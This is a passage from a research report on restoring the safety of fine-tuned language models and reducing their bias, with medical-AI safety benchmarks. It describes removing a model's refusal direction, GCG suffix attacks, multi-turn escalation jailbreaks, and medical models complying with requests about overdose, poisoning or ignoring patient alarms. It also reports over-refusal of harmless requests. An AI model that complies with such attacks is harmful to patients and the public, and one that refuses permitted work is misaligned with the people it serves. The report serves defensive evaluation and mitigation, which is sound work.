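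$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,P_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,\text{policy},y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is the request, $y$ is the student's own answer and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. After training, the student behaves much as if it had the policy in front of it.

Many of the generated requests are useless for training because the student model already handles them well. PolicyAlign therefore compares the probability the student assigns to its own answer with the probability it assigns to the teacher's, and keeps the requests with the largest gap. On a set of disguised harmful requests, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model resisted 87.6% of attacks after training on requests selected this way and 74.1% after training on randomly chosen ones.

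The table compares PolicyAlign with two simpler uses of the same policy on that model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| | Average attack success rate | Harmless but alarming-sounding requests answered | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.5% | 94.4% | 53.4% |
| Policy placed in the prompt | 19.3% | 85.2% | 54.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on safe answers | 8.0% | 81.6% | 40.4% |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% | 54.2% |

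PolicyAlign was only slightly safer than supervised fine-tuning. Its main advantages were that the model kept its mathematical ability and refused fewer harmless requests. Training took about 10 GPU hours for a 7-billion-parameter model and 16 for one twice as large, excluding the compute used by the model that wrote the training requests.

Wu and colleagues also trained models on the professional codes of American doctors and lawyers and of financial analysts. On a scale from 1 to 5, average harmfulness fell from 3.9 to 2.1 on one set of legal requests, from 4.3 to 2.2 on financial ones and from 1.8 to 1.1 on medical ones. This makes PolicyAlign attractive for a school or housing office that has a code of conduct but no labelled data. However, every experiment began with a developer's own chat model. Wu and colleagues did not test whether PolicyAlign can repair a model that no longer refuses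 harmful requests, or whether a model would keep what it had learned from a deployer's records. They also did not measure differences between groups, so it is unknown whether training on an anti-discrimination policy would make a model's decisions fairer.

### Adding a separate safety update

Task arithmetic treats the difference between two models' weights as something that a deployer can add to a third model. Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, used it to restore safety in a method they call RESTA. They first made an unsafe copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat by training it to answer 100 harmful questions. They then subtracted its weights from the original's and added half of the difference to each retrained model:

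$$\theta' = \theta_{\text{retrained}} + \gamma\,(\theta_{\text{safe}}-\theta_{\text{unsafe}}),\qquad \gamma=0.5$$

Each $\theta$ stands for all of a model's weights. Safe LoRA's difference $V$ includes every change that turned a raw model into a chat model. RESTA's difference is narrower, because the unsafe copy is still a helpful chat model and has mainly lost its refusals.

Bhardwaj and colleagues retrained Llama-2 on general instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi, on code and on mathematics. Across three sets of harmful questions, RESTA cut the average share of harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% after LoRA and from 9.2% to 1.5% after full retraining. The LoRA result also depended on deleting a random 30% of the retraining update and enlarging the rest to compensate. Task performance fell by about 2.4% after LoRA and 0.5% after full retraining. The main drawback is that someone has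 to build an unsafe model, but the same safety vector can then be used for every version retrained from the same original by the same method. *LSSF* (2026) refines RESTA by adding only a low-rank part of the vector.

RESTA restored safety less fully in other languages. After LoRA training on Chinese or English instructions, the models gave harmful answers to 53.6% of harmful questions in Vietnamese. RESTA reduced this to 27.4%, still well above the original model's 10.2%.

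With LoRA, a deployer can train a safety update separately and merge it with the update for the task:

$$W' = W + s_d B_d A_d + \lambda\, s_s B_s A_s$$

The subscript $d$ marks the update for the deployer's domain and $s$ marks the safety update. Each has its own scaling constant, $s_d$ or $s_s$, and $\lambda$ sets how much of the safety update to add. Suppose both constants are 2 and $\lambda$ is 0.5. For a small matrix, the sum might be

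$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+2\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.2\end{pmatrix}+0.5\cdot 2\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.3&-0.1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.2&0.4\\0.3&0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

The domain update changes the top row and the safety update changes the bottom one. A tempting shortcut is to add the $B$ matrices together, add the $A$ matrices together and multiply the results:

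$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+2\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.15\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.3\\0.25&1.15\end{pmatrix}$$

The shortcut raises the bottom-right weight from 1 to 1.15, although the safety update should lower it to 0.9. The shortcut scales the safety update by $\lambda^2$ instead of $\lambda$, and it multiplies parts of one update by parts of the other.

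Paramkusham made this mistake in the first version of the study and corrected it in the second. The faulty merge, which also left out part of the safety update, raised the attack success rate by 9.1 percentage points on average, compared with 1.3 for the corrected merge. The corrected merge still did not make the models safer overall, and it lowered Gemma-2's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, by a further 3.8 points.

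Researchers disagree about whether safety has its own directions in a model's weights. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that safety training with LoRA moved the weights in directions almost unrelated to those the model relied on most. Their similarity was usually below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 for full retraining. If safety does have its own directions, adding a safety update should not affect other abilities. But Paramkusham cites Ponkshe and colleagues, who found that safety and general ability share directions, which would explain why Gemma-2 lost accuracy.

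### Repairing the finished weights

The numbers a model computes internally, called activations, differ between harmful and harmless requests. Researchers can use this difference to find a "refusal direction". Shifting the activations in that direction makes the model more likely to refuse. Attackers have removed the direction from open models to stop them from refusing. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes SPECTRA, a method that strengthens the direction in a retrained model.

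SPECTRA takes the refusal direction $r$ from the developer's original model, using 160 harmful and 160 harmless requests. It then runs harmful requests through the retrained model and finds the directions in which one layer's output varies most. A matrix $\Pi$ keeps only the part of an output that lies in those directions. The method changes the layer's weights to

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top}\Pi W$$

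where $\alpha$ controls the strength of the repair. If the layer used to turn an input $x$ into the output $h = Wx$, it now produces

$$h' = h + \beta r,\qquad \beta = \alpha\, r^{\top}\Pi h$$

The correction $\beta$ is large when the output already points towards refusal and lies in the directions typical of harmful requests. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, a harmful request for which $r^{\top}\Pi h$ is 8 receives a correction of 0.8, while a harmless one with a value of 0.5 receives 0.05. The deployer therefore needs no separate filter to decide when to apply the correction.

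The formula does not guarantee small values for harmless requests, so this has to be tested. $\Pi$ kept between half and three quarters of the possible directions, which is not very selective. Chhabra and colleagues found that much of the selectivity came from $r$. At the point where the answer begins, the original model's refusal direction separated harmful from harmless requests much better than the retrained model's own direction did.

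SPECTRA was tested on five published medical, legal and financial models. The table gives attack success rates for harmful requests from each model's field and for GCG, an attack that adds a computer-optimised string of characters to a harmful request.

| Model | Field | Requests from the field, before | After | GCG attack, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Medical | 28.8% | 11.6% | 31% | 6% |
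| Llama-2-7B | Legal | 17.0% | 6.5% | 66% | 43% |
| Llama-2-7B | Financial | 8.5% | 7.1% | 62% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Medical | 20.0% | 5.4% | 36% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Financial | 71.8% | 7.0% | 66% | 1% |

The financial Gemma model improved most. The financial Llama model barely changed on financial requests, giving about two fewer harmful answers out of 142. The success rate of one other attack against the financial Gemma model rose from 8% to 10%. Medical exam scores did not change, but the financial Gemma model lost 5 points on a general reading test.

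SPECTRA changed the models' refusal rate on harmless requests by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points, whereas SafeMERGE raised it by an average of 15 points in the same test. The harmless requests came from Alpaca, the dataset that Chhabra and colleagues had also used to find the refusal direction, and few of them resemble harmful ones. The test therefore provides little evidence that models would still answer a clinic's questions about overdoses after SPECTRA. The method also needs some tuning for each model, because both $\alpha$ and the size of $\Pi$ varied between models.

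Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, developed a repair that needs less work per model. They find a safety direction $v$ in each layer of the original model and store the update $\lambda v v^{\top}W$ as a small LoRA file. The update is SPECTRA's formula without $\Pi$, applied in every layer instead of one. For models with 1 to 2 billion weights, finding the directions takes one or two minutes on a single graphics card. A deployer can attach the same file to any model retrained from that original, and detach it if it causes problems.

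Han and Takahashi tested it on models that other people had retrained and published. They compared it with RESTA and with SafetyLock, which adjusts a model's internal numbers while it runs. These scores are averages out of 100 for eight models from the Llama-3.2-1B family, including the raw model, and higher is better. "Harmless requests" measures how often a model answers harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

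| | Safety | Resisting cyber misuse | Harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's chat model | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 |
| Retrained models | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| With SafetyLock | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 |
| With RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| With Safety Direction Adapter | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 |

The adapter made the retrained models safer on average than the developer's chat model, but they refused more harmless requests than before the repair. RESTA restored less safety but slightly reduced refusals of harmless requests, so it may suit a clinic or advice service better. SafetyLock nearly halved the score for harmless requests.

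The averages don't show that three of the eight models got worse overall with the adapter, by 1.1 to 2.0 points across the four scores. In four models derived from the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.5, safety rose by 5.6 points but the score for harmless requests fell by 7.6. Part of this drop depends on which harmless requests the adapter's developer uses to find $v$. When Han and Takahashi switched to everyday Alpaca instructions, one of the three models that had got worse went from losing 4.8 points on harmless requests to gaining 1.2.

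### Why do the results conflict?

Paramkusham's study compares three kinds of repair under the same conditions. It retrained Gemma-2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and TinyLlama 1B (1.1 to 2.6 billion weights) on healthcare, legal and financial data. Each dataset came in an ordinary version and one with misleading statements and some wrong labels. With four training strategies and three random seeds, this made 216 runs. TinyLlama answered all 200 harmful requests before retraining, so only the other two models could become less safe.

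In those two, ordinary retraining raised the attack success rate by 3.3 percentage points on average. The largest rise was from 1.5% to 11.8%, for Gemma-2 on healthcare data. The misleading data made no consistent difference. None of the three repairs lowered the average rate below that of ordinary retraining. Preference training was neutral, the correct merge was close to neutral, and safety replay, which mixes safety examples into the data, raised the rate by another 9.6 percentage points.

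The quality of the safety data probably explains the failure of replay. Paramkusham used the preferred answers from HH-RLHF, most of which are helpful replies rather than refusals. Training Gemma-2 on them alone raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 24.5%. Mixing them into the healthcare data raised the rate by 45 points more than ordinary retraining did. Both healthcare runs used the same amount of domain data, but the legal and financial replay runs used over four times as much as the ordinary runs, which makes those comparisons harder to interpret. Results also varied widely with the random seed. Three replay runs of Gemma-2 on financial data ended with attack success rates of 2%, 15% and 69.5%. Deployers who mix in safety examples should check that the examples show refusals, and should train with more than one seed.

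The amount of damage probably matters more than model size. Paramkusham's models had lost only about 3 points, which left little for any method to restore. The original tests of Safe LoRA, RESTA and SPECTRA used models with 7 to 9 billion weights, so the methods might work less well on small ones. But RESTA also improved safety in Han and Takahashi's models, which belong to the same 1-billion-weight Llama family as one of Paramkusham's.

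Scoring errors can create or hide an apparent effect. The first version of Paramkusham's study reported that legal training had destroyed Llama 3.2's refusals, with an attack success rate of 70.2%. The scoring program searched for phrases such as "I can't" typed with a straight apostrophe, but the model often wrote them with a curly one, so the program counted those refusals as successful attacks. After Paramkusham corrected the error, the rate fell to 10.2%. The same error had made the safety update appear to destroy nearly all refusals in both models.

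Searching for refusal phrases, even when done correctly, does not measure harm, because a useless or irrelevant answer also counts as a successful attack. Hsu and colleagues' Alpaca-trained model "failed" on 86.7% of requests by this method, yet GPT-4 rated its answers only 2.25 for harmfulness on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. When Qi and colleagues trained the same model on Alpaca more briefly and had GPT-4 judge each answer, they counted 16.1% as harmful.

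AI judges often disagree with one another. Han and Takahashi used three and took the majority verdict, but all three agreed on only 22.4% of answers. Relying on a single judge could turn an average improvement in safety into a decline. Safety Direction Adapter's 2.6-point lead over RESTA is therefore a poor reason to choose between them. But scoring differences are unlikely to explain all of the financial Gemma model's fall from 71.8% to 7.0% under SPECTRA.

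## How can retraining reduce bias, and when does it add bias?

Retraining a model on records of one group being treated worse usually makes the model treat that group worse too. Retraining can reduce bias if the deployer changes the data or the training goal so that a person's group no longer predicts a worse outcome. The improvement is less reliable when the task, the group or the language changes.

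### Where does bias enter?

Some bias is in the model before the deployer retrains it. Wikipedia is a standard source of training data, and only 19% of its biographies are about women, as Davies, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) note in *Social Science Is Necessary for Operationalizing Socially Responsible Foundation Models*. Retraining on the deployer's own records then adds more bias.

Suppose a housing association retrains a model on its decisions about 10,000 equally qualified applicants. It approved 80% of the 8,000 in group A and 60% of the 2,000 in group B. Plain retraining reproduces this 20-point gap in the model's probabilities, because 80% and 60% fit the recorded decisions best. If the model samples its answers from those probabilities, the gap stays the same size. But many deployers set a model to always give its most probable answer. If group membership is all that distinguishes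 the applicants, this model would approve everyone, because both probabilities are above 50%. If group B's approval rate had been 45%, the model would have approved everyone in group A and nobody in group B, widening the gap from 35 points to 100.

The recorded outcomes are another source of bias, called label bias. If the association had approved group B at group A's rate, it would have approved 1,600 people in group B instead of 1,200, so the records show 400 people as refused who would otherwise have been approved. A model that copied every past decision would approve all 6,400 people recorded as approved in group A and all 1,200 in group B. Measured against those records, it would satisfy equality of opportunity perfectly while still refusing the same 400 people.

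Sometimes the data measure the wrong thing. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points to medical models that use past spending as a stand-in for illness. People who have trouble getting care cost less, so such a model rates them as healthier than they are.

Deleting group markers such as race or gender from the data rarely removes bias, because other details can reveal them. A postcode can reveal race, and a first name usually reveals gender. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, retrained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to recognise people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed. The model still recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones, because words such as "mother" remained in the text and revealed the person's gender.

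### How do the main methods work?

Counterfactual augmentation adds a copy of every record with the group marker swapped and the decision unchanged. In the housing example, it has this effect:

| | Marked as group A | Marked as group B |
|---|---|---|
| Original records | 6,400 of 8,000 approved (80%) | 1,200 of 2,000 approved (60%) |
| Swapped copies | 1,200 of 2,000 approved (60%) | 6,400 of 8,000 approved (80%) |
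| Together | 7,600 of 10,000 approved (76%) | 7,600 of 10,000 approved (76%) |

The model can no longer predict the decision from the marker, but the copies keep the original postcodes. If everyone in group A lives in the north of the city and everyone in group B in the south, the approval rate is still 80% in northern records and 60% in southern ones, and the model can learn the whole gap from the postcode. If only 90% of each group lives on its own side, a gap of about 11 points remains. A counterfactual test that changed only the marker would show no difference in either case, so the association could wrongly conclude that it had removed the bias.

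Rebalancing changes how much each kind of record counts. Equal numbers from each group would not be enough, since 2,000 records from A and 2,000 from B would still show 80% and 60%. The deployer has to balance the decisions within the groups too, for example by giving each record the weight

$$w(g,y)=\frac{\Pr(g)\,\Pr(y)}{\Pr(g,y)}$$

where $g$ is the group and $y$ the decision. The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and decision were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it really is. Approvals in group B get a weight of 1.27 and refusals 0.6, while approvals in group A get 0.95 and refusals 1.2. The weighted approval rate is then 76% in both groups. If the postcode was related to decisions only because it revealed the group, it stops predicting them as well. The drawback is that the association must know every past applicant's group, which swapped copies also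 require.

A fairness penalty leaves the data alone and changes the training goal:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\big|\bar p_A-\bar p_B\big|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss averaged over the records, $\bar p_A$ and $\bar p_B$ are the model's average approval probabilities for groups A and B, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the gap between them. In the housing example, setting $\lambda$ to 0.1 moves the best-fitting rates to 77.8% and 70.4%, and values of about 0.18 or more move both to 76%. The penalty still applies if the model uses the postcode instead of the marker, because it is calculated from the model's predictions, whatever inputs they are based on.

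This version pushes towards statistical parity, which suits applicants who are equally qualified. Where needs differ between groups, the deployer could penalise a gap in error rates instead, but it would have to calculate those errors from the recorded outcomes, which would reintroduce label bias.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a model can do well by fitting the majority. *RobustDebias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) instead adapts distributionally robust optimization, which minimises the loss on a mix of the data weighted towards examples the model handles badly. This significantly reduced bias in BERT, an older family of language models, with little drop in performance. Distributionally robust optimization helps most when a model fits a small group badly. It would not by itself help the housing association, because fitting group B's records more closely means learning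 the unjustified refusals.

Preference training is often more practical for a model that writes free text. The model learns from pairs of answers in which the more even-handed answer is marked as better. *BiasFilter* (2025) collected five answers to each of 3,000 prompts about religion, gender, age and race, and paired the least biased answer with the most biased. GPT-4 and human checkers then removed doubtful cases, leaving 2,301 pairs for one task and 1,894 for another. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) used an automatic score for gender bias and kept pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. This method is cheaper but reproduces any flaw in the score.

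Some preference data rewards reversing a stereotype rather than being even-handed. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which the prompt mentions a physicist getting ready for work. The preferred continuation describes a young woman, and the rejected one describes an older white man. Training on such pairs may be useful for fiction, but a housing officer needs a model that gives the same decision whichever of the two applies.

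### Does the bias come from the base model or the new data?

To test how much bias comes from the base model, Steed and colleagues changed RoBERTa's bias before retraining it on the biographies, which covered 28 occupations. These changes made very little difference after retraining. Even a version that started from random weights, with no earlier training, ended up with almost the same pattern of gaps between men and women. If most bias had come from the base model, deployers could have done little beyond choosing a better one.

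The new data explained much more than the base model's bias did. The researchers divided the rate at which the model recognised women in an occupation by the rate for men. A 10% increase in the prevalence of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% higher ratio, while a large reduction in the base model's bias was associated with an increase of only 0.5%. They found a similar pattern in a model that flagged toxic comments on Wikipedia, although the base model mattered somewhat more in that case.

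Balancing the pronouns in the biographies within each occupation hardly changed the gaps, and the gaps after balancing had a correlation of 0.94 with the original ones. Resampling changes how many women appear as surgeons but doesn't change the sentences about them.

Rebalancing worked much better for images. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, retrained an image model on 1,024 photographs to detect bags under the eyes. When women made up 20% of the people with eye bags in the data, the model's false positive rate was 46 percentage points higher for men than for women. Raising the women's share to 30% cut the difference to 27 points with no loss of accuracy, and raising it to 40% cut it to 5 points with a small loss. Reweighting the existing photographs also helped, though less.

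The base model's bias affected the results in some tasks but not others. A base model trained to tell men from women made the results more biased for four of the eleven features tested. The effect was stronger when the feature was hard to see, when it was closely tied to gender in the new data, or when there were few new examples. For earrings, about 512 photographs were enough to make the choice of base model irrelevant, while eye bags took about 4,096. A deployer with a few hundred records should therefore worry more about the base model than a deployer with tens of thousands.

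Both studies retrained every weight. LoRA changes far fewer, which might leave it less able to fit small groups. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full retraining on Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and two image models, with tasks that included detecting hate speech against different groups. It found no consistent pattern of LoRA being less fair. LoRA did worse in some cases, such as judging age and gender from faces with the smaller image model, but that disadvantage disappeared with the stronger one. The rank of the LoRA update made little difference to fairness. Deployers can choose LoRA for its lower cost without expecting it to be less fair, but they still need to check the results for each group.

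### Does the improvement carry over to other tasks?

If a developer could remove bias once and the improvement lasted through later retraining, every deployer would benefit. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) proposed this approach and reported that it could work in tasks such as detecting hate speech and predicting occupations. More recent tests on chat models have had mixed results.

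Xu and colleagues retrained six open chat models on StereoSet, a collection of stereotypes and their opposites, then tested them on BBQ, a set of questions about people. One question describes an office shared by a person who jogs and a person who uses a wheelchair, then asks who is productive. The table gives the share of answers that did not follow the stereotype. "Subtracting bias" works like RESTA, but uses a deliberately biased copy of the model instead of an unsafe one.

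| Model | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Subtracting bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 52.1% | 58.6% | 82.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 81.2% | 81.2% | 85.9% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3% | 44.4% | 43.4% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek-7B-chat | 53.9% | 46.3% | 60.8% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 46.8% | 43.8% | 53.5% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3% | 40.3% | 45.9% | 47.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning brought no useful improvement on the BBQ bias benchmark and made three of the six models clearly worse. Direct preference optimization (DPO) improved four of the six by 5 to 7 points. Subtracting bias looks far better on BBQ for most models, but it damaged their general abilities. Llama's score on a test of everyday cause and effect fell from 94% to 60%, whereas DPO and supervised fine-tuning left general abilities almost unchanged.

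The scoring also makes these figures hard to interpret. The correct answer in the office example is that nobody can tell, but the score counts "the person who uses a wheelchair" as equally good. A model that picked one of the two people at random would score 50%, and one that always favoured the wheelchair user would score 100%. The choice of test matters too, since the same supervised fine-tuning improved five of the six models in longer, open-ended conversations.

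*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) found a similar weakness. Its training brought models close to choosing stereotypes and their opposites equally often, without losing their abilities. But the models were still much more biased on questions whose context did not settle the answer. Housing and benefits offices deal with incomplete files every day, so they would most need the improvement to hold on questions like these.

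Even if the task stays the same, giving a retrained model new documents can make its answers more biased. Many deployers use retrieval, in which a program finds relevant files and adds them to the model's prompt. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) used DPO to train a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 8,000 dialogues about gender. On questions with no clear answer, the model's bias score fell from 10.0 to 6.3. With documents containing stereotypes in the prompt, the score fell only from 24.0 to 21.7, which left the retrained model more than twice as biased as the original model without those documents. An association that retrained its model carefully could undo the benefit by connecting it to old case files that contain stereotypes.

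### Does it carry over to other groups and languages?

Reducing one kind of bias can increase another. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested ten models in 160 experiments, each aimed at reducing bias about race, religion, gender or profession. They scored the models on both fairness and the ability to tell sensible sentences from irrelevant ones. The combined score improved significantly for the targeted kind of bias in only 20.6% of cases, and got significantly worse in 31.5% of the tests on other kinds.

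Three of the four methods only adjust the prompt or the model's internal numbers while it runs, so those totals are weak evidence about retraining. The fourth, BiasEdit, changes the weights. It reduced the preference for stereotypes in the intended category in 72.5% of runs, more often than any other method, but its results also varied the most. In one run it greatly reduced a bias it was not aimed at, but the model's ability to recognise sensible sentences fell by more than 20%, which a deployer who checked only for bias would have missed.

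More encouragingly, Xu and colleagues found that DPO on gender examples alone reduced other kinds of bias about as well as DPO on examples of every kind. Supervised fine-tuning needed the full range of examples to generalise best. The two studies used different methods and measures, so neither settles how DPO on a deployer's own data would affect groups missing from it.

There is a similar risk when a model is retrained in one language and used in others. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) retrained chat models on English data and tested them in other languages. Supervised fine-tuning on Panda, a set of 95,000 sentences altered to counter bias, reduced bias in nearly every case. The reduction was strongest for age and gender, which Panda covers, and weaker for social class. DPO with only 1,100 examples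 reliably reduced bias in just two models.

After English training on Panda, models also answered general questions less accurately and replied in the wrong language more often. Improvements tended to carry over less well to languages with little training data, such as Maltese and Catalan. Neplenbroek and colleagues therefore recommend reducing bias in the language people will use.

Training a model to forget something has similar limits. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) trained Aya-Expanse-8B to forget facts or stereotypes in one of ten languages at a time. The model forgot facts about invented authors mostly in the language used for training, and removing a stereotype in English did not always remove it in Hindi. The effect spread more between languages with similar grammar. Forgetting in English also damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text,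 most of all in Indonesian.

### Can a general model be fair at all?

Raman and colleagues argue that fairness depends on who uses a model, for which decision and on whom, so it is not a property of a general model. In their example, training a model to avoid racist language could make it useless for finding racially restrictive covenants, old clauses in property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning or occupying a home. A fair housing group would want a model that can read and report such clauses, while a landlord's chatbot should never write one, so no single setting would suit both.

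A model's use becomes known when someone retrains it. A housing association knows who applies, what it decides and which errors hurt people most, so it can choose a fairness measure and test for it. Wang and Russakovsky make a similar argument, calling the fine-tuning dataset a practical place to intervene because harms are hard to foresee before anyone has chosen a task. The results with RoBERTa also support the argument. But it works best for a model with one narrow job. A library that retrains a general assistant for its visitors knows little more about their questions than the developer did, and the retrieval experiment shows that a known use can change after training ends.

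Davies and colleagues warn that if developers ignore bias, each deployer has to pay to reduce it, and those who do the most fall behind cheaper competitors. They want developers to reduce the bias they can and document the rest. This is compatible with Raman and colleagues' view, since a developer can measure stereotypes in a model without promising that every use of it will be fair.

Some unfairness also cannot be detected by any single deployer. If employers, schools and landlords all build on the same base model, the same flaw could disadvantage one person in hiring, education and housing. Raman and colleagues want developers to disclose who uses their models so that auditors can look for such patterns. Developers of open models can rarely do this because they cannot see who uses their models.

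## What has retraining done for safety and equity in healthcare?

Medical retraining does not reliably make a model safer, and several medical models answer many more harmful requests than comparable general models. Retraining works better when someone chooses or rewrites the training examples with safety in mind. On equity, one team got models to treat hypothetical patients more alike. Another narrowed the gap between women and men but widened the gaps between ethnic groups. In a third study, small models read a Pakistani hospital's notes much better after training on some of those notes.

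Most of this evidence comes from exam questions and written cases. Only the Pakistani study and one from Stanford tested models on text from real patients' care, and neither followed what happened to the patients.

### What do medical safety tests measure?

A model can refuse to explain how to build a bomb but still help a doctor hide a mistake from a patient. In 2024, Tessa Han and colleagues released MedSafetyBench, a set of harmful medical requests based on the American Medical Association's nine principles of ethics, including those on privacy and patient welfare. A judge model scores each answer from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for full help. Han's team also retrained medical models on harmful requests paired with safe answers, and the models became safer.

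MedSafetyBench mainly covers what doctors must not do. Patients face a further risk because they may not recognise bad advice. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore used PatientSafetyBench, a set of 466 short questions from a patient's point of view. It covers dangerous advice, overconfident diagnosis, acting as a doctor without a licence, misinformation and discrimination. Teaching a model to refuse criminals would not prevent it from giving a polite but unsafe answer, such as one that confidently names an illness from two symptoms.

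### Does medical retraining alone make models safer?

In *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 2,345 three-turn conversations in Japanese, based on 67 guidelines from the Japan Medical Association. In one example, the user starts with an innocent academic question, moves to a fictional setting and ends with an openly harmful request. Two judge models scored every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest).

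The most useful comparison is between Qwen3 and the II-Medical models, which their developer retrained from it. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the model with 8 billion weights, and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the one with 32 billion, so the larger model lost more. The medical models' weaknesses also appeared in English. As a group, they did poorly on Japan's medical licensing exam, so better medical knowledge, at least in Japanese, did not make up for the lost safety.

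Across all models, the median score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the third. The test's design explains part of that fall, because the conversations become more harmful as they go on. Still, a hospital that tests its chatbot only with single questions would not see how it responds to a persistent user.

A second test gave less consistent results. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) had 72 language models control a simulated robot in a patient's room. They gave each model 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm, give one patient another's medicine, or refuse water to a patient who speaks a foreign language. A judge model counted a violation whenever a response broke at least one of the American Medical Association's principles.

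The test included fourteen medical models and the general models they were based on. Seven of the medical models had fewer violations than their general counterparts. The average violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower in the medical models, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The UltraMedical models improved, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models got worse. MedGemma's 4-billion-parameter version got worse, but its 27-billion-parameter version improved.

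The choice of base model mattered more than medical retraining. The median violation rate was 72.8% for open models and 23.7% for closed ones, and newer and larger open models tended to be safer. A hospital that wants a safer open model would therefore probably gain more from choosing a newer or larger base model than from using a medical version of an old one.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found much larger differences between medical and general models. Its test, MedHarm, has 1,100 questions in ten categories, including deliberate overdose, covert poisoning and harm to pregnant women. Many sound like professional enquiries. The table compares four models based on Llama 3.1, all with 8 billion weights.

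| Model | Unsafe answers | Answers with usable harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat model | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | 61.2% | 47.5% |

These figures do not prove that medical retraining removed the models' safeguards, because a model built from the raw version of Llama would never have had Meta's safety training. The second model changed least, and its name suggests that it was built from the chat model. For a clinic choosing a model to download, though, the risk is the same whether retraining removed the safeguards or the model never had them.

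UltraMedical improved in the robot test but did very badly in MedHarm. One likely reason is that all 17 Llama-family models in the robot test had violation rates above 60%, which left plenty of room for improvement, whereas Meta's chat model had almost no room to improve in MedHarm. MedHarm also depends more on medical knowledge, because a useful answer about poisoning requires knowing doses and drug interactions, while a robot can push a patient out of bed without any medical training. Li and colleagues argue that medical retraining adds this knowledge without teaching the model when to withhold it.

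Neither test is enough to determine whether a medical model is safe for a particular job. A clinic whose chatbot answers questions about medicines should give more weight to MedHarm and PatientSafetyBench than to the robot test. It should also ask the chatbot harmless clinical questions, including some about overdoses, to check whether it refuses them.

### Can a deployer choose medical examples that cost less safety?

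The medical data is part of the problem. HealthCareMagic-100k contains about 100,000 real exchanges between patients and doctors on a consultation website. Shi and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, score the doctors' answers for safety, and only 27.7% counted as relatively safe.

In one exchange, a patient had pain and a swollen neck 36 hours after root canal treatment and asked whether it was safe to fly and go diving. The doctor saw no need to postpone the trip and prescribed doses of an antibiotic and painkillers without asking about allergies. This would be poor advice from a doctor or a chatbot. But the scoring also penalises chatbots for some things that doctors may properly do, such as prescribing a specific dose, because a chatbot cannot examine the patient. Training on even a good doctor's records can therefore teach a chatbot unsafe habits.

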